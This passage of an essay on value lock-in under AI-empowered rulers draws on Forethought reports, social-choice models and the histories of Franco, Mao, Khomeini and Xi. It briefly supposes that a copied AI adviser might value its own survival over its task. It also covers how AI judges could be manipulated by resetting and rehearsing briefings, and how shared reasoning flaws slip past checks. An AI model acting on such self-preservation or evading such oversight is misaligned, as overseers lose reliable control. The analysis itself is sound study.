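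### When the original can't follow the question

Suppose the ruler stores a copy of herself, and three thousand years later her successors ask it whether four digital believers who have merged into one mind should count as one member of the church or four. The copy has never heard of digital people. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's Sumerian priest, it would need a long education to understand the question, and that education might change its values.

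The ruler's successors have to choose how much to tell a copy of her. A copy that hears little will keep its values but may give a foolish answer, while one that spends fifty years studying the new world can give an informed answer but may no longer speak for the ruler. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that information essential to a case could cause values to drift, and propose having less-informed copies question the more-informed ones. Another AI could search for an accurate summary of a more-informed copy's new opinion that would make a less-informed copy reject it. If the less-informed copy hears the summary and is sure that the other copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken, that counts as evidence of drift.

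This test would catch a copy that had turned against the church, but also one that had made a discovery the original could not appreciate from a summary. If a ruler thought slavery was natural, an early copy of that ruler might be certain that a later copy who opposed it had gone astray. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods can suppress changes that come from reflection as well as the drift that most people would want to avoid, and they hope that many institutions would let reflection influence them.

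Words can also change their meaning. An AI's goals usually depend on other concepts, and it is unclear what happens to the goals if the AI's understanding of those concepts shifts. The ruler's instruction to keep the country faithful, for example, depends on what counts as a country and as faith. If most citizens one day live as software on computers orbiting the Sun, an AI might decide that the country is the land they left behind, and that keeping a few priests there fulfills the instruction.

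The institution could appoint one central interpreter, and test the other AIs only on whether they understand its rulings and intend to follow them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tend to favour this for complicated goals. Each ruling could be made with great care, and distant parts of the institution would be less likely to develop rival versions of the faith. But a mistake by the interpreter would spread throughout the institution, so they suggest several interpreters who settle their differences before anyone acts.

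### Errors that pass every check

A reader of the lock-in report raised a harder problem, using the example of a civilisation that has permanently committed itself to creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design of matter would produce pleasure twice as efficiently as the old one. The argument seems sound only because of a flaw in how the AI reasons, and the new design actually produces something else. The other AIs share the flaw, so when they check the argument, they approve it.

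The civilisation in this story still wants pleasure but has stopped making it. The religious ruler faces the same danger even if her faith is perfectly secure, because protected reflection leaves questions about means open. She could accept a bad argument about how to serve her faith, and this could do as much damage as a good argument against the faith itself.

Voting doesn't protect against a weakness that all the judges share. If there is a 1 percent chance that an argument exploits a flaw common to all eleven judges, adding a thousand more with the same flaw won't bring the chance of a bad ruling below 1 percent. Judges with different designs would help more, but a ruler who wanted identical values in every judge might be reluctant to vary their designs much.

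Longer reflection also creates more chances to be persuaded by a bad argument. Gloor warns that an AI searching for arguments that persuade many people may find ones that work by exploiting features of the human mind. One example is a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, and might feel as though they had been converted to a new morality. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility of ideas so potent that merely considering them makes someone likely to adopt them and then resist any further change. They compare these ideas to black holes. If a filter misses one in 10,000 bad arguments and the AI encounters 10,000 of them, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through.

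The ruler could try to guard against bad arguments by fixing something more specific than a general goal, such as the exact form of worship. Similarly, the civilisation in the story could have committed itself to the original design of pleasure-producing matter. But that design might have been a poor one, and a mistaken argument could still persuade the AIs to pursue it in a disastrous way.

In reply to the objection, one of the report's authors thought an institution could stop dangerous reasoning by being "unreasonably conservative", but called this a bad idea. Most AIs would stick to narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. The objector doubted that anyone could separate work on technology from philosophy, since using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions about it.

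The reply was more optimistic about institutions that care about getting things right, since they would have plenty of time to repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many different reviewers check it. It was more pessimistic about institutions strongly attached to their current views. This is a serious problem for protected reflection, because the ruler has given up open-mindedness about her faith, and she would need it to help her find a flaw in her AI's reasoning on that subject.

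### Who briefs the judge?

Someone could also mislead the judges on purpose. An AI assistant may influence its user even if its makers intend it to be neutral, since it has to choose what to mention and how to word it. Gloor doubts that complete neutrality is possible, and thinks an assistant could also lead people astray by wrongly believing that it knew their values better than they did. Outsiders might simulate a person's reflection in advance to learn how to influence the result.

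A judge that can be reset is especially easy to rehearse against. Suppose a minister who wants to close the monasteries gets hold of a copy of the ruler's stored self. The minister can try a thousand briefings on it, resetting it after each refusal, then give the official judge the one that worked. The judge will have no memory of the attempts and no reason to be suspicious. Letting some copies decide how to brief the others would make this harder, as long as the minister doesn't control what those copies hear. The ruler would also have to guard the stored mind as closely as she guards her weapons.

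The judges may also be unwilling to serve. Gloor notes that simulated people, including copies of oneself, might not always cooperate with experiments. A copy of the ruler created to serve as a legal adviser and soon be deleted might care more about its own survival than about the monasteries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that frequent resetting and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds, and perhaps to AIs as well, though they think it may be possible to design AIs that such treatment would not harm.

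### How well it might work, and at what price

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident that an institution could preserve information and hold off rivals than that it could prevent internal drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They also assume that someone can build AIs that pursue the goals their makers intend. A dominant ruler would face a simpler version of that problem than AI companies do today, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and, with no competitors to fear, the ruler could take decades to study each system before trusting it.

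They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by stagnating completely. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel, which would need a lot of new technology. They still think such stability is more likely than not possible, unless the society meets aliens, and they consider a probability of at least 20 percent fairly well supported. These estimates are about whether people could achieve stability if they were willing to make the necessary sacrifices.

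The religious ruler might not be willing to ban philosophy or technology. She wanted an AI partly to understand her doctrine better, and a ban on philosophy would probably have to cover most theology. In the earlier example, protected reflection was 24 points better than open reflection, so if she lost more than that by understanding her doctrine less well, she would do better to let the AI question everything. She could lose even more from a ban on technology. If it came before her people could leave the Earth, her church would end with life on the planet, which the ageing Sun is likely to destroy within one to two billion years.

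A ruler may also find that nothing milder than refusing some philosophical investigations would protect her values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy wherever it leads might eventually behave in much the same way, perhaps because some form of moral realism is true. In that case, only institutions that refused some investigations could keep different values for ever, and the three writers hope such institutions would be uncommon.

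## Would a ruling group choose differently from a single ruler?

A ruler who governs alone can weigh that drawback against her own fears. Suppose instead that a council of nine controls the country and its AI. All nine belong to the national church, nobody outside the council can remove them, and they decide by majority vote. Each member has to consider how the other eight might change, as well as how she might change herself.

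A member of a ruling group can be worse off when her colleagues change their minds than when she changes her own. If she loses her faith and closes the churches, she at least gets what she then wants, but if her colleagues lose their faith and outvote her, the churches close while she still wants them open. Self-interest can also make a member fear her colleagues' changing values, even if she doesn't care whether her own goals survive. She might happily trade her faith for easy contentment, for example, and still be harmed if the others changed and cut off her income.

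The risk that a ruling council will abandon a doctrine depends on how evenly its members are divided. Suppose each of nine members independently has a 10 percent chance of turning against the doctrine over twenty years. If all nine support it now, the chance that five or more will turn against it is below one in a thousand, so the doctrine is much safer than it would be with a single ruler. If only five support it, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them will turn against it, which would end the majority unless an opponent came to support it. Members who all discuss theology with the same AI may also change their minds together, in which case the doctrine is hardly safer with nine rulers than with one.

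MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a way to remove such worries. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate it closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. To do the same, a group of nine rulers would first have to agree on whom to copy.

### Refusing a reform that the rulers would like

A change of doctrine can also shift power within the group. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this kind of problem in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In each period of their model, the current rules determine who can change the rules. Those people decide whether to do so, knowing that a change may put somebody else in charge of the next decision.

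One of their examples is an elite that rules through an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would do better under a constitutional monarchy. But the middle class would then decide what came next, and it would choose full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

The council could face the same choice over doctrine. Say the present doctrine is worth 5 to its members in every period, counting both their comfort and how well events fit their values. A milder doctrine would calm the country and be worth 8 to them. But it would also admit reformers to the council, who would have the votes to revise the doctrine again, and after that revision the present members would get 2 in every period forever.

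Let d, the discount factor, be the weight that members give to the next period relative to this one. Keeping the doctrine is worth a steady 5. Revising it pays 8 for one period and 2 in all the later ones, which is worth the same as a steady

8(1 − d) + 2d = 8 − 6d

This is more than 5 only if d is below 0.5. Members with a d of 0.9 would value the revision at 2.6 and refuse it.

The result depends on what the reformers would do with their new power. Suppose going further would admit radicals, who would abolish the church, an outcome the reformers would hate. Patient reformers would then stop at the milder doctrine, so the present members could safely adopt it and collect 8 forever. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin conclude more generally that an arrangement can last because the alternatives people prefer to it would not last.

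Longer lives make self-interested rulers more resistant to revision. Suppose a period is ten years, and an old council member has an even chance of surviving it. If she also discounts the next decade by a tenth, her d is 0.45. The revision is worth 5.3 to her, so she votes for it. If medicine raised her chance of surviving each decade to 99 percent, her d would be 0.89. The revision would then be worth about 2.7 to her, and she would vote against it. A member who cares what happens to the church after her death may already have a d close to 1, so a longer life would change her vote less. MacAskill notes that rulers who could live indefinitely would want to preserve the existing order out of self-interest alone.

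AI could have a similar effect on people with ordinary lifespans. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in their Forethought report that AI could speed up technology and politics so much that people would live through far more upheaval each year. If the reformers' next revision came in ten months instead of ten years, even an old ruler would expect to live to see it.

### Disagreements about the default

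A group can get stuck even if no newcomers join it. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study negotiators whose preferences change over time, and whose latest agreement stays in force until they reach another. For example, two rulers might both want strict heresy laws in troubled times and mild ones in calm times, but one is slightly quicker to see trouble. Both must agree to any change in the law. In a calm year both would prefer mild laws, but the more anxious ruler may still vote to keep the strict ones, because she would need her colleague's consent to restore them. In a crisis, her colleague may refuse to tighten mild laws, because he would need her consent to relax them again.

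Dziuda and Loeper show that, under certain conditions, such negotiators never reach an agreement. This can happen however similar their preferences are, if they are patient enough. A council of long-lived rulers might therefore leave its doctrine unchanged for centuries even if no member is devoted to it.

### When nobody knows whom a change will suit

Members may not be able to foresee who would gain from a new doctrine. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) models a group choosing between a safe policy that benefits everyone equally and a risky one that benefits only some members. They have to try the risky policy to find out which members it benefits.

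Each member of a ruling group runs two risks that a single ruler doesn't. A new doctrine may suit most of her colleagues but not her, and they will then keep it, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Or it may suit her but too few of her colleagues, and the majority will then vote to go back, which he calls winner frustration. Both risks make members less willing to try anything new.

Suppose the old doctrine pays s = 5 a year, and the new one pays an average of g = 10 to those it suits and nothing to anyone else. Those it suits find out after five years on average, and everyone discounts the future by 5 percent a year. Strulovici's formula for a single ruler says to go on trying the new doctrine as long as the chance that it suits her is at least

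μs / (μg + g − s)

where μ is the discount rate divided by the yearly rate at which good news arrives, here 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. The answer is about 17 percent. She accepts such poor odds because she can keep the doctrine if it suits her and drop it if it doesn't. In an extremely large group, members would insist on a 50 percent chance, at which the new doctrine pays as much as the old one from the start. One person's discovery would have almost no effect on what such a group did next, so learning would be worth nothing to its members. A council of nine would be more cautious than the single ruler too.

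In some versions of the model, a group rejects a policy with a higher expected payoff than the current one. Good's theorem implies that free information can't be expected to harm a single agent whose goals stay fixed. But free information can harm a member of a group even if nobody's goals change, because the other members will act on it too.

In *Collective Experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019) tested a simple version on 96 students who voted in groups of three. A safe project paid each member 350 tokens, while a risky one paid 500 to those it suited and 50 to the others. Midway through a trial of the risky project, the group could stop or continue. According to the theory, if exactly one member had learned that the project suited them, the other two should always have stopped the trial, because if it turned out to suit one of them as well, the third could be outvoted. Groups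 stopped in only 33 percent of these cases, and about as often when nobody had learned that the project suited them.

This is weak evidence against the theory, because the voters had little at stake. By the experiment's numbers, continuing was worth about 346 tokens to each uncertain voter and stopping 350, a difference of about 20 cents. Freer and colleagues think the students were too optimistic about their chances. Rulers might also be too optimistic, but they would be risking their careers and their church.

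### Founding texts and shows of loyalty

A divided council may keep its founding text because its members can't agree on a new one. Suppose three factions of three members each want a different amendment. The founding text is worth 5 to each faction, while an amendment is worth 9 to the faction that proposed it and 4 to each of the other two. Every faction prefers its own amendment to the founding text, but prefers the founding text to the other amendments. Each amendment therefore loses by six votes to three, even though it would raise the factions' combined value from 15 to 17.

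A text can also unite people because it is vague. One faction may read "the state shall honour the faith" as a promise of money, and another as a ban on unbelievers in office. An AI that questioned each faction about difficult cases could make the text more precise, but might show the factions that they had never agreed.

Members may also defend the text to prove their loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and make it harder for others to cooperate with them. On a ruling council, proposing an open inquiry into the faith could look like the first step towards leaving it.

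Suppose 20 percent of a ruling council's members are secretly disloyal. Half of the disloyal members would propose an inquiry, and so would 10 percent of the loyal ones, out of curiosity. A member who proposes one then has a 56 percent chance of being disloyal. Loyal members who realise this will keep quiet, and if only 2 percent of them still speak up, the figure rises to 86 percent. The council could end up without an inquiry that most of its members privately wanted. A secret ballot would help, since curious members could vote for an inquiry without anyone knowing how they voted.

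Saying that you are certain is weak evidence that you are, because doubters can say it too. If members of a ruling group could alter their own minds and let colleagues inspect the result, they could offer much stronger evidence, as MacAskill's political extremist does by adopting an irrevocable preference for one party. A single ruler doesn't have to prove her loyalty to anyone, so she can openly question whether her scripture is genuine.

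### How a group can be more open

Disagreement can also prevent lock-in. The three factions could not agree on an amendment, and they might not agree on which reading of the text to make permanent, for the same reason. Their members would also hear objections that a single ruler could avoid.

A group is also more likely to include someone with good values. Suppose 5 percent of potential rulers would work out what is best and act on it. A council of nine picked at random would have a 37 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 5 percent for a single ruler. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider shares as low as one in a million, and then even a council of nine would almost certainly include none. Rulers also aren't picked at random. MacAskill expects people who seize power to be unusually prone to traits such as narcissism and sadism.

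One well-meaning member could achieve a lot by bargaining. In the three-faction example, the winning faction could give 1.5 of its 9 points to each of the others, leaving the factions with 6, 5.5 and 5.5. All three would then prefer the amendment to the founding text. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large gains from such trades between people with different moral views. If one group cared only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

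Rulers who belong to the same church may have less to trade than rulers who care about different things. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, since no act of worship would satisfy them both. Bargaining can also turn into extortion. A ruler who knows that a colleague cares about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless the colleague gives way. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value.

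### Agreements that an AI enforces

The council refused the milder doctrine because it could not trust the reformers to stop there. They might sincerely promise to stop, but once they had the votes they would have no reason to keep the promise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people who disagree could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the power to enforce it.

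The table shows what revising the doctrine would be worth to present members with a d of 0.9 under different agreements. Keeping the old doctrine is worth 5.

| Agreement | Payoff after the first period | Value of revising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.6 |
| A one-period trial, then an automatic return to the old doctrine | 5 | 5.3 |
| No further revision | 8 | 8 |
| Guaranteed posts and incomes, for members who mainly fear losing office | 7 | 7.1 |
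| Guaranteed posts and incomes, for members who mainly fear for the faith | 3 | 3.5 |

A ban on further revision is best for the present members. The reformers would also accept it if they prefer the milder doctrine to the old one, since without the ban they would get neither revision. The present members would agree to revise as long as the ban had at least a 45 percent chance of holding forever, assuming it would otherwise fail after one period.

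A trial period is only slightly better than refusing, but it commits the council to very little. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017), a summary of Dziuda and Loeper's work, suggests that legislators would respond better to economic shocks if they could credibly commit to short-term solutions. The two rulers who disagreed about heresy laws could relax them for five years, after which the more anxious one could get the strict laws back without her colleague's consent.

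The guarantee protects posts and incomes but still allows the doctrine to change. In the last two rows, both kinds of member lose 6 points from the further revision. For members who mainly fear losing office, the guarantee restores the 5 points that come from lost posts and incomes. For those who mainly fear for the faith, it restores only 1. Protecting rulers' positions could therefore make self-interested rulers much more willing to reflect, but devout rulers only slightly more.

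All these agreements require members to trust the enforcer. MacAskill says a treaty of this kind between two countries would need a way to verify that every military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. Council members would likewise have to check that no colleague had given the AI a hidden loyalty.

The power to make binding commitments could also do harm before the council reached any agreement. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that when two parties are dividing something, the one who commits first can get much more. A member might rush to make herself permanently unable to accept any change to the founding text, so that the others would have to accommodate her. If two members did this with incompatible demands, no agreement could satisfy both. The council would therefore benefit from banning such commitments early, before anyone had worked out what to demand.

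### Fixing values or fixing a procedure

A ban on further revision fixes the council's values, because it holds even if every member later wants to change them. An agreement can instead fix how the council will decide and leave the result open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution might need much of what an institution built to preserve one doctrine would need, including AIs that nobody can corrupt.

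Strulovici describes a procedure that could overcome the loser trap and winner frustration. Before trying a new policy, members agree that the number of votes needed to continue it will rise on a fixed schedule. A council trying a new doctrine might require two votes to continue it after a year, four after five years and six after ten. The doctrine would survive only if it suited enough members to gain supporters fast enough to meet each new requirement. In Strulovici's model, the right schedule gives the best result for the group as a whole.

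The laboratory experiment gives a reason for caution about such schemes. Freer and colleagues also tested the rule that was best in theory, which did not let groups vote midway through the trial. These groups adopted the risky project more often, whether or not it benefited them overall. Simple majority voting did better on the whole, because the midway vote ended some trials that over-optimistic voters would later have made permanent. An AI that held rulers strictly to a schedule could remove a similar chance to correct mistakes.

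A procedure can also favour some values over others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would also block most changes. If each of the nine members had an independent 80 percent chance of accepting a sound revision, the revision would pass 98 percent of the time by majority vote and only 13 percent of the time by unanimous vote. A council that required unanimity could therefore keep most of its doctrines while truthfully saying that all of them were open to question.

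## What have past rulers done to keep values from changing?

Some rulers have openly banned questioning of their doctrines by law. Francisco Franco had ruled Spain since winning its civil war in 1939. On 17 May 1958 he proclaimed twelve principles and declared them "permanent and unalterable", but Spain became a democracy within twenty years.

Cases like this can show whether powerful people care what happens to their values after they are gone, and whose changes of mind worry them. But a ruler who forbids questions about a doctrine may be protecting the doctrine, his own position, or both, so it helps to ask whether he was willing to follow the ban himself.

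### Franco's unalterable principles

Franco's principles committed Spain to the Catholic faith, a Catholic monarchy, and representation through families, municipalities and official unions instead of political parties. Franco later republished them with his other constitutional laws in *Decreto 779/1967, de 20 de abril* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1967). Any law that violated the principles was void, and everyone who took public office had to swear to them.

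*La tardía definición programática del régimen de Franco* (de Diego González, 2005) traces the fears behind the 1958 law. A note attached to one draft warned that once the men who had fought the war were dead, their grandchildren might not know why they had fought, and the blood would have been wasted. Emilio Lamo de Espinosa, who worked on rival drafts for Spain's fascist party, the Falange, worried that a fickle future king might destroy the state from inside. He wanted principles that nobody could legally revise, so that changing them would require overthrowing the legal order.

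At least one insider, the newspaper editor Emilio Romero, disagreed. He wrote in his own draft that the Spanish people did not issue permanent political commands, but his colleagues discarded the draft.

None of these men seems to have worried that Franco himself would change, and the laws hardly restrained him. He made nothing like the deed that Parfit's nobleman signed to restrain his older self. He kept the sweeping powers he had held since 1938 and 1939 until a successor took over, and he could ask parliament to drop an heir it had already accepted. Two official bodies could challenge a measure for breaching the principles, but Franco, as head of state, would decide those challenges for as long as he lived.

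Even so, the 1958 law is hard to explain as a way of keeping Franco in office, because his position was already secure and the law mattered most after his death. He and his supporters apparently cared what Spain would be like after they were gone, although the factions around him also had positions to defend while he lived.

Even under Franco, the principles did not prevent all change. One of them required Catholic doctrine to inspire Spanish law, so a change in doctrine could require a change in the law. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to religious freedom, and Franco then had to amend Spain's charter of rights to recognise it.

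### The heir who swore to them

In 1969 Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos de Borbón as his heir. In *Ley 62/1969, de 22 de julio* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1969), he vouched for the prince's "total identification" with the principles. The law also set out the oath of fidelity that Juan Carlos would swear. According to de Diego González, before the prince swore it, he asked his tutor, Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, whether he could later move Spain to liberal democracy without committing perjury.

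Franco had good reason to feel sure of Prince Juan Carlos, who had spent twenty years in Spain being prepared for the role. The constitutional lawyer Torres del Moral, in *De la monarquía vigilada a la monarquía parlamentaria*, quotes speeches from 1970 in which the prince reminded audiences of his oath and spoke of basing the country's development on the ideals of the war dead. If the prince was already thinking about democracy in 1969, his values may not have changed much afterwards. In that case, Franco had picked someone who did not fully share his own values, and an oath could not reveal that.

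Franco died in November 1975. *El Mensaje de la Corona*, from Spain's Ministerio de la Presidencia, reproduces the summons to the 22 November session at which Juan Carlos was to take an oath again and become king.

By then some lawyers had found a way to change the supposedly unchangeable law of 1958. Franco's constitutional laws could be amended with the consent of parliament and a referendum. Carlos Ollero, a professor of political theory, argued that this procedure must also apply to the 1958 law, since no separate one existed for it. Torres del Moral thinks this was a poor legal argument and, perhaps for that reason, a good political move. He himself makes a broader claim, that no legal system can coherently forbid its own amendment. In his view, a clause that claims to do so is a political declaration that lasts only as long as it is backed by force.

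Fernández-Miranda, now president of parliament, drafted a short reform bill and gave it to the prime minister, Adolfo Suárez. The National Council, which Franco had charged with defending the principles, complained that the preamble was too open to popular participation, so Suárez deleted it. Fernández-Miranda then sent the bill straight to the full chamber. According to Torres del Moral, promises about the new political era and gifts of travel helped win over some members.

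Parliament passed the bill on 18 November 1976, and voters approved it on 15 December. The resulting law, *Ley 1/1977, de 4 de enero, para la Reforma Política* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1977), based the state on the sovereign will of the people and provided for a lower house elected by universal suffrage. It had the same rank as Franco's constitutional laws and did not mention his principles. *Reforma Constitucional*, another publication of the Ministerio de la Presidencia, called it the first piece of a new constitution but said that it started from existing law. The constitution of 1978 formally repealed the principles.

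Franco's parliament thus let people it could not control make the next decision. In the model of resisted reform, a patient elite would refuse to do this. The parliament's members may have thought the old order could not last without Franco. Many also joined the conservative parties then forming, so they may have expected to keep some power.

The arrangement was also flawed because it made the king, the person most able to undermine the principles, the final judge of whether anyone had breached them. Lamo de Espinosa's circle had wanted strict supervision of the future king, but the men who wrote the final text trusted the monarchy more. After a referendum, nobody could bring a challenge. Torres del Moral concludes that the dictatorship gave the king the means he used to dismantle it.

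### Mao and the third generation

Mao Zedong relied less on law than Franco did. He believed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had betrayed the revolution after Stalin's death, and feared the same would happen in China. In July 1964 the party's main newspaper and its theoretical journal published a long attack on Khrushchev that warned of Western hopes for "peaceful evolution" in China's third or fourth generation of leaders. It listed five requirements for successors. They had to be genuine Marxist-Leninists, serve the great majority of people, work well even with those who disagreed with them, follow the party's rules for collective decisions, and be modest enough to admit mistakes.

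These requirements left a lot of discretion to whoever judged the candidates, and in practice that was Mao. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution and urged students to attack officials, teachers and old customs. Young people could question almost any authority except Mao and his ideas. The campaign removed his expected successor, Liu Shaoqi, from power, and Liu died in custody in 1969. The party's constitution then named Lin Biao as Mao's successor. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao.

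Mao's fear for the revolution is difficult to separate from his fear for himself. Liu and others had gained influence after the famine that Mao's economic policies caused, and the Cultural Revolution removed them from power. But a leader who wanted only to stay in power had safer options than throwing his own party into chaos. The 1964 text also discussed leaders who would take over decades later, after Mao's death.

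If Mao meant to secure those leaders' loyalty to his ideas, he failed quickly. He died in September 1976, and within a month his successor had arrested the most prominent surviving leaders of the Cultural Revolution. By the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from office, was the dominant figure, and the party was turning to market reforms. In 1981 the party formally condemned the Cultural Revolution as a disaster. Mao had tried to pick people with the right values, but his violent methods gave many of the survivors a strong reason to reject those values.

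### Khomeini and the interests of the state

Iran's 1979 constitution made Twelver Shia Islam the official religion forever and gave a Guardian Council the power to block laws that conflicted with Islam. A 1989 revision also barred amendments that would change certain features of the system, including the Islamic character of the state, rule by a religious leader, the official religion and the democratic character of the government.

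Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution and then the state, treated some religious rules as less fixed than others. During the 1980s the Guardian Council repeatedly blocked economic and labour laws on religious grounds. In January 1988 Khomeini answered that government was one of Islam's primary ordinances and took precedence over secondary ones, even prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. He said the state could suspend a religious practice if the interests of Islam and the country required it. A month later he set up a new council to settle disputes over blocked laws.

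This can be read as protected reflection, in which Khomeini kept his final goal and revised the means. If Islam could not flourish in Iran without an Islamic state, then preserving the state might justify suspending a pilgrimage. A less charitable reading is that the means had replaced the goal, and that Khomeini was now prepared to give up parts of the religion to keep the government that was supposed to serve it. He may not have seen any difference between the two, and on either reading he remained free to decide what his fixed commitment required.

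The 1989 revision of Iran's constitution shows the same mixture. Khomeini ordered it shortly before he died, and voters approved it in July, the month after Ali Khamenei succeeded him. It protected the office of leader by closing some provisions to amendment, but it dropped the requirement that the leader belong to the highest rank of Shia clergy. Khamenei did not hold that rank when he was chosen. The change relaxed a test of religious learning that had been meant to keep the leader faithful. The closed provisions outlasted Khomeini by at least thirty-five years, far longer than Franco's outlasted him.

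### Two readings of the Soviet collapse

Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2012. The next month he told officials in Guangdong province that an important reason for the Soviet collapse was that Soviet communists' ideals and convictions had wavered, according to excerpts that later circulated outside the party. He complained that in the end nobody had been man enough to resist. In January 2013 he blamed the Soviet party for letting people repudiate its history, including Lenin and Stalin.

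The Chinese party acted on this diagnosis. In a 2013 circular, it warned officials about constitutional democracy, "universal values", Western ideas of journalism and unfavourable accounts of the party's past. Xi also stressed the party's control of the army. These measures targeted the convictions of officials and the public, but they did not bind Xi himself. In 2018 the legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit. The party had already added his "Thought" to its constitution, so members must be faithful to a doctrine that he is still developing.

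It is especially hard to tell here whether Xi is protecting values or power, because one of the values the party protects is its own rule. Even if he cared only about ruling, he would still want officials to believe that the party should rule. It is also too early to know whether these measures will last, since Franco's and Mao's failed under their successors and Xi has not yet had one.

Xi's diagnosis points to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 after rising through the same party schools and promotions as his colleagues. He first tried to make socialism work better, and in 1987 he still said he was looking for answers within it. By 1990 he had agreed to give up the party's guaranteed monopoly on power, and in 1991 he backed a draft programme close to European social democracy. His commitments seem to have changed while he held office, through steps that each looked to him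 like an improvement. Economic failure and pressure from rivals also pushed him, so his reflection was far from undisturbed.

Openness led to the loss of nearly everything Gorbachev wanted to save in 1985. By the standards he held later, he had also corrected serious mistakes, though he did not want the Soviet Union to break up. A devoted communist and a conscientious ruler could therefore draw opposite lessons about whether to avoid what happened to him, even if they agreed on the facts.

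They might also disagree with Xi about the cause. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. If Caplan is right, stricter teaching about Lenin might not have preserved their faith, because the evidence against the system came from abroad. Under a ruler of the whole world, there would be no foreign societies to provide such evidence.

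### Unamendable clauses in a democracy

Democratic politicians have also put values beyond amendment. Those who wrote West Germany's Basic Law in 1949 had seen the Nazis use elected office to destroy a democracy, and they feared later voters and legislators much as Franco's supporters feared a later king. Article 79 therefore forbids any amendment that would abolish the division of the country into states or affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which cover human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

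The German clause differs in who is bound and who decides. It applied to the people who wrote it as soon as they took office, and an independent court enforces it. It also protects people's freedom to argue about nearly everything else, including through elections, and legislators have amended other parts of the Basic Law dozens of times. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers dispute how much a new constitution could change.

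The clause has lasted more than seventy-five years, but this doesn't prove that it preserved German democracy. Most Germans have supported its principles throughout, so nobody has had both the wish and the votes to abolish them. Torres del Moral's argument about force would apply if that changed.

| Case | Whose change of mind caused the worry | Did it restrain its makers? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
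| Franco, 1958 | A future king and later generations | Hardly | Until about a year after his death |
| Mao, 1964 | Party officials and the young | No | Until about two years after his death |
| Khomeini, 1979 and 1989 | Later leaders and legislators | Hardly | At least thirty-five years after his death |
| Xi, from 2012 | Party officials and the public | No | No succession yet |
| West Germany's drafters, 1949 | Later voters and legislators | Yes | Still in force |

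All four rulers tried to influence other people's values but did almost nothing to keep their own from changing. This fits psychological research finding that people underestimate how much they will change. The rulers also had selfish reasons to avoid restraints, since anyone able to hold Mao to his principles would also have been able to remove him. Their conduct is therefore good evidence that some rulers want their values to outlast them, but much weaker evidence that rulers would guard against changing those values themselves.

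We also can't tell from five cases how common it is for rulers to want to preserve their values. These cases are well known because somebody tried to keep a doctrine from changing, and far more rulers never thought about it.

### How much does a ruler's death matter?

Franco's and Mao's arrangements both failed soon after their deaths. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. But they also report an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years.

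The two claims are compatible. Sandberg's figure is an average over dictators, many of whom fall to coups, revolts or invasions long before old age. Caplan was writing about two unusually durable regimes, in which the party outlived its leaders and a new leader could change its course.

The four years could mislead, because ageing has mattered little to the average dictator only while something else usually ended his rule first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dictator has an 8 percent chance each year of being overthrown and a 4 percent chance of dying from age. He can expect to rule for about 8 years. Without ageing he can expect 12.5, a gain of roughly four. Now suppose that loyal AI soldiers and police cut the chance of overthrow to 0.1 percent a year. He can then expect to rule for about 24 years with ageing and about 1,000 without it.

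MacAskill points out in his Forethought essay that earlier rulers died, could not precisely choose the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably serve their goals after they were gone. Future rulers might escape all of these limits, so the failures of Franco and Mao are weak evidence that similar attempts would fail again. We also don't know what past rulers would have done with better tools. A dictator who settled for an oath might have wanted much more, or might have hesitated if the choice had been permanent.

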